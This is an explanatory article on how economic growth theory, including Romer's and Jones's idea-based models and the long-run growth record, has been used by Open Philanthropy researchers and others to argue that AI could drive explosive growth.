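# Economic growth theory in the case for explosive AI-driven growth

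## What growth economics explains and why AI forecasters turned to it

Economic growth theory is the study of why the output of goods and services rises over time, and why it has risen faster in some centuries than in others. Between about 2019 and 2023, a small group of researchers who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence used models, measurements and historical data from this field to argue that AI able to do most human work could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. They called this explosive growth. Economists have since accepted some parts of the argument and disputed others.

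The quantity at issue is gross world product (GWP), the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). It is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Only final goods count, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted separately from the loaf. Quality also matters, so a better phone counts for more than a worse one. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) explains that GWP also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because whatever buyers spend becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore rise because there are more people or because average income rises, and historically both have happened. Tom Davidson did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

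### Two records of growth

*The Facts of Economic Growth*, a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, puts GDP per person in the United States at about 3,000 dollars in 1870 and more than 50,000 in 2014. That nearly 17-fold rise works out at about 2% a year, and the rate barely changed over the period. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived during those years without raising it. Jones (2023) gives this as a reason for caution about AI in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*.

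Economists use the United States as a stand-in for the "frontier", the richest countries of the day. World output has grown about 3% a year since 1900, somewhat faster than frontier income per person, because population has risen and poorer countries have been catching up. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth close to that rate for 2026, at 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

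The longer record looks nothing like this. Ten thousand years ago, world output took roughly 3,000 years to double. In the data series used by Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the ancient figures are rough guesses about population and living standards, and Davidson allows that growth may have been more or less flat from 5000 BCE to 1500. But it did speed up at some point. Near-constant growth describes particular countries over a particular period. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare income per person in the United States since 1820 with the world's since 1500 to make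 the point that such growth is not a law of nature.

Extending the American trend gives income growth of about 2% a year in 2100, while extending the long-run world data, using one of the curves researchers have fitted to it, gives 30% a year within a few decades. Davidson would trust the recent, better data for the near future and give the long-run data more weight further out. That is reasonable, but to choose between the two extrapolations we need to know what produced each pattern and whether it is still operating.

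### What 30% a year means

A quantity that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. A century of growth at 3% multiplies output 19-fold; at 30%, that takes a little over eleven years. Davidson illustrates this with technology. The electrification of British and American factories and homes ran from about 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone, which cost about 10,000 dollars in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could progress as slowly as they do now, as long as total growth kept this pace. Such growth would not necessarily be good for people.

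*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a year counts as explosive only if gross world product (GWP) exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds from a collapse. If a disaster cut world output by 40% and output grew by 40% the next year, it would still be at 84% of its old peak.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between growth that is fast and growth that is getting faster. The three imaginary economies in the table all start with an output of 1 and take 24 years to reach 2.

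| Kind of growth | Rule | Year output reaches 4 | Year it reaches 8 | Year it reaches 16 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same amount every year | 72 | 168 | 360 | Falls |
| Exponential | Adds the same percentage every year | 48 | 72 | 96 | Constant, about 2.9% |
| Superexponential (here hyperbolic) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 36 | 42 | 45 | Rises |

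The hyperbolic economy passes 30% growth at about year 44 and reaches infinite output in year 48. No real economy can produce infinite output, so an equation of this kind can describe at most a limited period of history. For its first 24 years, the hyperbolic path runs slightly below the exponential one, so an observer with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other and miss the coming acceleration. Explosive growth as defined above doesn't require a hyperbolic path, though. An economy that jumped to a steady 30% growth rate would also qualify.

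### Capital, labour and technology

Economists describe how an economy makes things with a production function, an equation that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. A common version is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, today about a third. Because the two exponents add up to one, the function has constant returns to scale: build a second copy of every factory, staff it with as many workers again, and output doubles.

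Doubling the machines alone raises output much less. Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. The next billion would help less, and after ten billion, another billion would make hardly any difference, because each laptop needs a person to use it. This is called diminishing returns to capital. With α at one third, doubling capital while labour and technology stay fixed raises output by only 26%.

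Since machines also wear out, investment cannot keep an economy growing by itself. Suppose *A* and *L* are both fixed at 1, people save a fifth of output, and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital then climbs towards 8 and output towards 2, where growth stops. At that point people save 0.4 a year and 0.4 of capital wears out, so all investment goes to replacing old machines. Doubling the saving rate would speed up growth only until output reached about 2.8.

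The remaining term, *A*, is usually measured as total factor productivity (TFP), the output left over after statisticians subtract the estimated contributions of capital and labour. In Jones's accounts for the United States since the 1950s, TFP accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in income per person. Rising education and skills contributed 0.5 points and a larger share of the population in work 0.2, while capital, measured relative to output, contributed nothing. "Technology" is a loose name for TFP, since Jones attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 points to talented people moving into jobs that suit them better, which is not invention in the ordinary sense. TFP growth in American private business has also slowed, from an average of 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% between 2003 and 2022.

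Growth models differ most over where *A* comes from. In an exogenous growth model, the economist assumes that technology improves at some constant rate, without explaining why, and works out the consequences. Davidson found that most of the papers projecting GWP to 2100 use this kind of model, including those behind climate forecasts, and that they typically take the future labour force from United Nations population projections. Such papers offer no independent evidence against explosive growth, because their steady growth follows from the assumption of steady technological progress.

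An endogenous growth model explains technological progress within the model, usually as the result of people looking for ideas. It builds on Paul Romer's 1990 observation, which later won him a Nobel Prize, that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers to become more productive, but any number of people can use a single idea, such as the harnessing of electricity. Income per person therefore depends on the whole stock of ideas, and the growth of that stock depends on how many people are searching. Because an endogenous model explains more than an exogenous one, it can be wrong in more ways, but economists can use it to study what would happen if something other than people did the searching.

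### Inputs that output can buy

An input is accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is the clearest example, since a richer economy invests more and ends up with more machines. Technology is also accumulable when a richer economy supports more research, while land is barely accumulable, if at all.

Labour used to be an accumulable input, meaning that extra output led to more of it. When most families lived close to hunger, more output meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Because labour, capital and technology all grew with output, the economy had increasing returns to accumulable inputs. Doubling all three would more than double output, since there would be twice as many factories and each would be more productive. Growth then speeds up from one century to the next, if progress does not get harder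 too quickly. From about 1880, though, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer increased the supply of labour.

Davidson uses this to explain both historical records. Growth accelerated while labour was accumulable and levelled off soon after it no longer was. This explanation may be a little too tidy, given how poor the early data are. He notes that most papers on very long-run growth instead attribute the rise in the growth rate to a one-time change in the structure of the economy around the Industrial Revolution. That account gives little reason to expect AI to raise the growth rate again, although it does not rule it out.

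AI software that can do a person's job would let firms add labour by buying more computers. If such software existed for nearly all jobs, extra output could again be turned into extra labour, and the labour supply could grow much faster than any human population.

### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by σ percent. When σ is below 1, capital and labour are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

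The difference is large once one input becomes abundant. If an economy has one unit of capital, one unit of labour, equal weight on each and an output of 1, the effect of multiplying its capital by a thousand depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, output rises to almost 2, and no amount of extra capital can raise it above 2. If σ is 1, as in the production function above, output rises about 32-fold. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, output rises about 500-fold.

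Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their review, interpret the evidence as showing that σ between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1. This fits the laptop example and a history in which machines took over weaving and ploughing but people were still needed for everything else. They see the central question about AI as whether it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour that accumulating capital can drive growth by itself, which would take more than replacing people in some jobs.

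### The question for growth theory

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much to prioritise the risks of advanced AI. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted an estimate that "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year, had a roughly 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Because her definition was economic, the forecast could be checked using economics as well as computer science. Davidson reasoned that if economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year for the rest of the century, the estimate had to be too high.

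The question for economics was whether growth theory rules out, permits or predicts a tenfold rise in the growth rate if AI can do the work people do. To rule it out, economists would need to identify a mechanism that keeps growth near its present rate even when labour is no longer scarce. To show that theory permits it, they would need only one defensible model in which growth reaches 30% a year. To predict it, they would need to get the same result from different models, using parameters they had measured rather than picked to produce that result.

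Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models consistently imply explosive growth once AI can substitute for people in most or all tasks, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. Trammell and Korinek, in a review published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically, but they don't estimate how likely full automation is. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones considers an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects "weak links", the essential tasks that machines still do badly, to delay it until automation has removed the vast majority of them. The Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the forecast in its title on Jones's essay, while granting that AI itself will keep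 improving very fast.

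## How growth models entered AI strategy

Open Philanthropy's researchers drew on about two decades of earlier work that applied growth economics to AI. Some of it was by an economist, and some was by AI theorists who wanted economists to help them.

### Forerunners, 1998 to 2018

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson wrote two papers on the future of growth, which he revised over the next few years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided economic history into three periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each far faster than the one before, and asked whether a fourth might follow. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a futurists' mailing list, he suggested that output in this fourth period might double every one month to four years. By May 2000, he favored a doubling time of about two weeks. Such estimates depend heavily on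 the choice of curve because there are so few past transitions to fit it to.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson took a textbook growth model and changed the labour term, so that labour became the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them. Output then grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + a\,g_H + c\,d}{1 - b - c}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth of general technology, $g_H$ the growth of the human population and *d* the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* measure how much production depends on human labour, on ordinary capital and on computers. Hanson assumed 1% growth in technology, 1.5% in population, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes *d* about 35%. While computers only assist people, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, and the economy grows 4.3% a year. Once machines can fill human jobs, labour's 0.25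 moves over to computers, so that *a* falls to zero, *c* rises to 0.27 and growth rises to 45%. The economy now depends much more on an input that gets cheaper very quickly, and no longer on a slowly growing population.

Hanson meant these assumptions to be conservative, and his main model kept technological progress at a fixed rate. He still expected some readers to dismiss the 45% figure, so he cited his own work on growth modes, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every year or two. That date has passed and the economy is still growing about 3% a year, though Hanson attached large uncertainty to the date.

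Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, borrowed a different idea from economics, returns on investment. He and Hanson had argued on a blog in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute in terms of returns, asking whether each round of improvement makes a bigger one possible when an AI works on designing better AI. He compared this with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, builds up gradually if *k* is slightly above 1, and explodes if *k* is far above 1. Yudkowsky read Hanson's view of AI as roughly the gradual case.

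Yudkowsky distinguished this "intelligence explosion" from the faster growth in Hanson's model, because Hanson had considered machines that match human workers but none that surpass them. Yudkowsky had no measurement of *k* for AI. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could count against some of the curves. He hoped that economists, or modellers who knew some economics, would take this up.

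Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the record of past growth as a basis for forecasting. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a 2017 post, he listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years for the first, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. He argued that somebody in 10,000 BC could have predicted the date of spaceflight or automated fishing to within a few per cent just by estimating the date of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters today, he thought, should likewise try to predict when the economy will double every few years, which he expected in roughly 20 to 80 years. One reader objected that growth had fallen since the 1960s even though output had doubled three more times, which seemed to have no precedent. Christiano had already conceded in the post that extending the curve was speculative, but he thought it even more speculative to assume that forty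 years of slowing growth would continue forever.

A year later, Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would transform the economy gradually before it reached its most powerful forms. He used economic growth to distinguish a slow takeoff from a sudden one. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. That means four years of growth averaging 19% a year before any year of 100% growth. AI Impacts, a research group, applied a version of this test to the past and found only two apparent cases in which growth had jumped without a slower doubling first, both before 3000 BC. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson.

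### Growth as a definition

Open Philanthropy first defined transformative AI qualitatively, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he was preparing to make the risks of such AI a major funding priority that year. Open Philanthropy put the chance of such AI arriving by 2036 at 10% or more.

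Cotra used the comparison to define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth rate tenfold. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this definition covers anything with that effect, so a forecaster can ignore whether the AI is one program or many, or whether it has feelings. Cotra admitted that this made the definition less concrete. As a stand-in, she forecast the date when somebody could afford the computing power to train a single model that would speed up growth that much if it were copied and used everywhere.

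Cotra's forecast used growth economics to define the event it was predicting, but not to calculate the date. She estimated the computing power required mainly by comparison with the human brain, and her estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She and her colleagues believed that a "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person, would be enough to raise growth tenfold. The forecast relied on this economic claim without deriving it from a growth model.

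Cotra (2020) wrote that the idea for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* came out of conversations with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano. She added that the conclusions were her own and that the draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She circulated the draft online in September 2020 to collect comments.

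Cotra told Filan that the answer would affect how Open Philanthropy spent its money. If there was a good case for a chance of tens of per cent within 10 to 20 years, it would give AI risk a larger share of its spending on threats to humanity's survival, and give those threats a larger share of its total spending. It could also fund more specific work, because it might already know which institutions would build the systems and what kind of system they would build. A wait of 40 to 80 years would favour slower investments, such as work with high-school students, because the people to persuade might be the successors of today's researchers.

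### The long record as a prior

Before Cotra circulated her draft, Open Philanthropy had asked whether the past gave any reason to expect growth to speed up again. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published in June 2020, David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to output since 10,000 BCE and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He credited two influences, Hanson and the economist Michael Kremer, who had done similar work on population in 1993.

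Roodman did not take the date literally. He found it paradoxical that the best mathematical description of the past predicted an impossible future, and he doubted that he had gained much insight. But he had learned that any system that grows faster as it gets bigger is unstable, and could collapse as well as explode. For a grant-maker, this meant that the range of possible futures was wide and that it was worth spending money to make the bad ones less likely.

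Here the growth record serves as a prior, an estimate held before looking at evidence specific to AI. Roodman's statistical model doesn't include AI, so it cannot show whether AI would accelerate growth. But the model makes it harder to dismiss 30% growth merely because nobody has seen it before.

Ben Garfinkel, who later became acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), challenged even this use. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he concluded that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than the accelerating curves suggest, partly because the prediction can depend on the years used to estimate the model. Christiano and Roodman, whose work he questioned, commented on an earlier version.

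### A check on the forecast

By the time Cotra's draft came out, economists had written several models in which AI transforms growth, but an AI strategist would have had trouble finding them. Trammell and Korinek collected them in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in October 2020. The paper was meant to show economists which possibilities worried people who expected a "singularity", and to introduce those people to the economists' tools. Anders Sandberg's earlier survey of singularity models had mostly covered work that did not connect AI to standard economics. Trammell and Korinek set out what each model implies for output and wages, including cases in which AI slows growth.

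Davidson had the narrower job of checking Cotra's forecast against economics. Cotra had given transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, which Davidson thought were high probabilities for an extraordinary claim. Karnofsky prompted him to look into it, and Cotra guided the work throughout. Open Philanthropy published his report in June 2021.

This test could have refuted Cotra's forecast, but passing it gives only limited support. Good grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 would have ruled out transformative AI as Cotra defined it. Davidson found no such grounds, and he also found a plausible theory in which AI that replaces workers and researchers produces explosive growth. His findings supplied much of the economic argument that Cotra's forecast had assumed, but they didn't confirm its 50% or 80% figures, which still rested on her estimates of computing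 power. Davidson also thought stagnation was highly plausible, since growth could slow as the number of researchers rose more slowly.

The people who reviewed his drafts in depth included Korinek, Trammell, Garfinkel, Roodman, the growth economist Jakub Growiec, and Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in 2008. Charles Jones and three other economists sent comments. Open Philanthropy published reviews alongside the report.

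### Karnofsky's essays

Karnofsky brought this work to a general audience in 2021 in a series of essays, "The Most Important Century", on his blog Cold Takes. In the blog's *Forecasting transformative AI*, he again defined transformative AI without a growth rate, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He focused on what he called PASTA, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. In a growth model, such systems would replace researchers. Karnofsky was therefore defining the AI by something that might cause faster growth, whereas Cotra had defined it by the faster growth itself.

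He called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew of, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it. In *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*, he argued that it was valuable for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

Karnofsky did not think the case depended on growth following one smooth curve through history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he treats it as undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than growth before farming. This could have come from continuous acceleration, as in Roodman's model, or from separate modes, as in Hanson's. If there were separate modes, one can still ask whether another, faster one is possible. This argument is weaker than an extrapolation because it gives no date, but it depends less on poor ancient data.

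### Growth models as a simulation engine

Davidson next used growth economics to forecast AI progress. He released a draft in January 2023, and GovAI hosted a talk on it in March, chaired by Garfinkel. The final version, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can automate all of them. Davidson simulated AI research the way growth economists simulate the economy. He used semi-endogenous growth models, in which each further advance takes more research than the last, to calculate how much research spending improves chips and algorithms. In the simulation, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of that research.

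Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for instance as the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 30%, but decided against it because AI's abilities might improve explosively while bottlenecks held back their effect on GDP. Cotra's definition has the same weakness, at least for anyone who wants a warning, because an AI could become dangerous before it showed up in the growth statistics.

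In the simulation, Davidson's median year for AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 under Cotra's method. He kept her assumptions about how much computing power it would take to train the AI, but allowed for larger budgets, AI's help with its own development, and the possibility of automating work sooner by running AI on enormous amounts of computing power. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code. Davidson credited Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanked Christiano, Cotra, Korinek and Yudkowsky, among many others, for feedback.

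Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, found the approach refreshing. Futurists had argued inconclusively for decades about whether a few slow tasks would delay everything else, and Davidson had turned the issue into a parameter he could vary. But the model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. Alexander suspected that forecasters with so many choices tend to adjust them until the answer looks sensible, and the model's forecast of 2043 closely matched opinion at the time. He also reported that Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040, partly because of Davidson's work. The two forecasts should not count as independent evidence, since they share an important input and each influenced the other.

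In September 2023, Epoch AI published its own review of the arguments, *Explosive Growth from AI*, with support from Open Philanthropy. It was written by Erdil and Besiroglu, who had both given Davidson feedback on the takeoff report. The review aimed to extend Davidson's 2021 analysis with a fuller account of what might prevent explosive growth, including regulation and the difficulty of developing capable AI.

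Researchers have kept using growth models for simulations since then. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, is also built on semi-endogenous growth, and adds costs for expanding computing capacity and other capital quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone, with a fixed amount of hardware. If it could, the years it takes to build new chip factories would not be enough to slow the process. Yudkowsky wanted economists to study a similar question in 2013.

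## Theory: how ideas and researchers drive growth

Most of the argument for explosive growth relies on an equation for how fast researchers produce new ideas. Paul Romer put such an equation at the centre of growth theory in 1990, and five years later Charles Jones changed one exponent in it. In Romer's version, a large research workforce is enough to keep growth steady. In Jones's version, growth slows unless the workforce keeps expanding.

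### Why ideas give increasing returns

According to *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), most economists in the early 1980s thought that nothing else in the economy could influence productivity growth. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) instead treated this growth as the result of firms paying for research. He described technology as instructions for combining raw materials. For example, a century earlier the only way to make images with iron oxide was to use it as a pigment, but by 1990 people were putting it on plastic tape to record video. Because these instructions are non-rival, a firm pays for them only once.

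Romer's example is a firm that makes hard disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote "trillion", a slip that leaves the ratios unchanged.) To double its output, the firm can build a second factory and hire another 100 workers, but it does not need a second design because both factories can use the first. Suppose the firm had also spent twice as long on the design, 20,000 hours, and got a 30-megabyte drive. Two factories would then make 6 million megabytes, which is three times the output from twice the inputs. Output triples even though the second 10,000 hours of design work added only 10 megabytes to each drive, half as much as the first.

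If *A* stands for ideas and *X* for everything else that goes into production, the example says that

$$F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X) \quad \text{and} \quad F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)$$

Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling ideas as well more than doubles it. Because everyone shares the same stock of ideas, more researchers can make everyone better off.

Increasing returns also make it harder to pay for research. If the firm sold each drive for what it cost to make one more, its revenue would cover the wages and the factory and leave nothing for the design. Romer therefore assumed that firms have some market power, through patents or copy protection. This lets them charge more than the cost of production, and the difference pays the engineers. Other researchers can still learn from the design without paying for it, so in Romer's model the market puts too few skilled people into research.

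In Romer's model, growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning education and training. He did not think that population by itself drives growth. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. Later models usually simplify by counting researchers instead of measuring human capital.

### The equation for new ideas

A general version of the equation is

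$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

The left side is the technology added per year. *L* is the number of researchers, not all workers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how the number of researchers affects the output of ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas; if it is below 1, they produce less than twice as many because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Researchers can use earlier discoveries, such as the internet, to make new ones, which raises φ. They also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it.

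Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi - 1}$$

In Romer's model φ is 1, so the last term drops out and growth depends only on the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. If λ is also 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists call this a scale effect. A research workforce that grows 4% a year becomes seven times as large in 50 years, so an economy that started with 2% growth should end up with 14%.

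Growth did not rise with the number of researchers in the twentieth century. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts the growth of American income per person at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, growth fell from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970, while the number of researchers kept rising. *Growth Without Scale Effects* describes the same pattern in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where research effort rose after the war and growth stagnated or declined. *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth* treats the lack of evidence for scale effects in developed countries as an established fact. φ = 1 could still hold if research takes decades to pay off or if something else held growth back, but that other factor would have had to offset a several-fold rise in research almost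 exactly for decades.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used this evidence to argue against the scale effect and proposed a modified version of Romer's model, which keeps the increasing returns from sharing ideas but sets φ below 1.

### Steady growth from a growing workforce

When φ is below 1, the term $A^{\varphi-1}$ shrinks as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Growth can stay constant only if the workforce expands fast enough to make up for this. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, then $L^{\lambda}$ grows at λ*n*. If technology grows at rate *g*, then $A^{\varphi-1}$ shrinks at (1 − φ)*g*. Growth is steady when these two rates are equal, which gives

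$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\varphi}$$

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology is growing faster than this, research gets harder more quickly than the workforce expands, so growth slows. If technology is growing more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up.

This growth model is called semi-endogenous because growth comes from people looking for ideas, as in Romer's model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which economists usually treat as given.

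Let β = 1 − φ, which measures how fast research gets harder, and let *r* = λ/β, the returns to research. The formula then simplifies to *g* = *rn*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far.

For example, take λ = 1 and φ = −2, which is close to the −2.1 that the Open Philanthropy report uses, based on American data. Then β is 3 and *r* is one third. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology grows about 1.3% a year and doubles every 53 years. Over those 53 years the research workforce doubles three times, providing the eightfold increase needed to keep technology growing at the same rate after it has doubled. Income per person grows faster than technology because a richer economy also builds more machines. If capital's share is one third, income per person grows about 2% a year.

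Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers, which then continues to grow 4% a year as before. In Romer's model, this would permanently double the growth rate of technology. In Jones's model, the growth rate doubles at first, but researchers reach the harder problems sooner and it gradually returns to 1.3%. Technology ends up permanently about 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Raising the growth rate permanently in this model would require the number of researchers to grow faster than 4% a year.

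### The knife-edge problem

Economists have struggled for decades to find a theory in which growth stays exponential in the long run, a surprisingly difficult task. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Davidson's report, Korinek explains that growth, left to itself, dies out if returns to accumulable inputs are decreasing and speeds up if they are increasing. It stays exponential only if returns are exactly constant.

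Economists call a condition like this a knife-edge. One parameter must have one exact value, and if it is slightly off, growth eventually goes to zero or to infinity. The equation for ideas has a knife-edge at φ = 1:

| Value of φ | Number of researchers constant | Number of researchers growing at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Growth speeds up, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date | The same, but sooner |
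| Exactly 1 | Growth is constant | Growth speeds up without limit |
| Below 1 | Growth falls towards zero | Growth settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ) |

In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson argues there is no reason to expect φ to be exactly 1. How quickly the easy discoveries run out has little to do with how much the internet helps researchers. He writes that expecting these two effects to cancel out is like giving one tennis player a broken arm and the other a broken leg and expecting an even match.

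Older models also produce steady growth only under an exact condition. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, growth comes from accumulating capital, and it is steady only if doubling the capital per worker exactly doubles each worker's productivity. If productivity rises only 1.9-fold, growth fades away, and if it rises 2.1-fold, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Robert Solow, who founded modern growth theory in the 1950s, wrote of this kind of model that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, growth comes from education, and it is steady only if people who know twice as much learn exactly twice as fast.

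In 1999 Jones classified idea-based growth models by their knife-edge conditions. In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models cannot produce steady growth without a knife-edge condition. The proof does not show that every such condition is implausible, and Growiec agreed with Davidson about this in private. Each condition needs its own defence. For instance, one can defend constant returns to labour and capital together by imagining that doubling both creates a second, identical factory, which doubles output.

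The knife-edge also matters less over a century than in the very long run, when growth falls toward zero or technology becomes infinite. Suppose the number of researchers is constant and technology starts out growing 2% a year. After 75 years, growth is still 1.7% if φ is 0.9 and only 2.4% if φ is 1.1. In the second case, technology does not become infinite for 500 years. A forecast to 2100 that assumes φ = 1 could therefore still be roughly right if the true value were 0.9 or 1.1. This makes the missing scale effect a stronger reason than the knife-edge to reject φ = 1.

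Jones's model produces steady growth for any φ below 1, but only if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Davidson finds this condition much less troubling. Population grew roughly exponentially over the past hundred years, and Jones gave a biological reason to expect this, namely that people reproduce in proportion to their number. The model also assumes that φ is constant, but if φ drifted between, say, −3 and just under 1, growth would vary without vanishing or exploding.

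Another reviewer of Davidson's report denied that this is a knife-edge. Earlier models need a parameter that nobody can observe to be "just so", and the reviewer doubted that economists still base their work on those models. The semi-endogenous models link productivity to the number of people doing research, and this link holds whether or not that number grows exponentially. The reviewer seems right to me about the equation, which gives a growth rate for any number of researchers, rising or falling. But this makes little difference to the forecast, because the reviewer agreed with Davidson that slower population growth should mean slower productivity growth.

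Korinek objected to the framing of the problem. He wrote that any theory that makes predictions rules out most of what could happen, and that Newtonian physics imposes very stark restrictions. A theory should be judged by whether its restrictions are plausible and fit the evidence. Newton's law of gravity needs an exponent of exactly 2, and people accept this because astronomers have measured it. By this standard φ = 1 still does badly, since twentieth-century data count against it. Korinek thought the report was reasonably balanced on this question, but he wanted a stronger warning that the relationships behind all these models might not be stable.

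### Attempts to avoid the knife-edge

Some economists kept φ at 1 and instead removed the scale effect by assuming that a bigger population supports more kinds of product, with researchers spread among them. *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth* calls these models fully endogenous or "Schumpeterian". If the population and the number of products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and growth doesn't change. But these models need exact values for two parameters, because φ must equal 1 and the number of products must rise in exact proportion to population.

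Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) is the most ambitious attempt to explain steady growth without a knife-edge condition. In his model, firms invest in improving their own technology, with increasing returns. Growth would explode if the number of firms were fixed, but new firms keep entering and spread the investment more thinly. Peretto argues that the pursuit of profit brings in new firms at just the rate that keeps growth steady.

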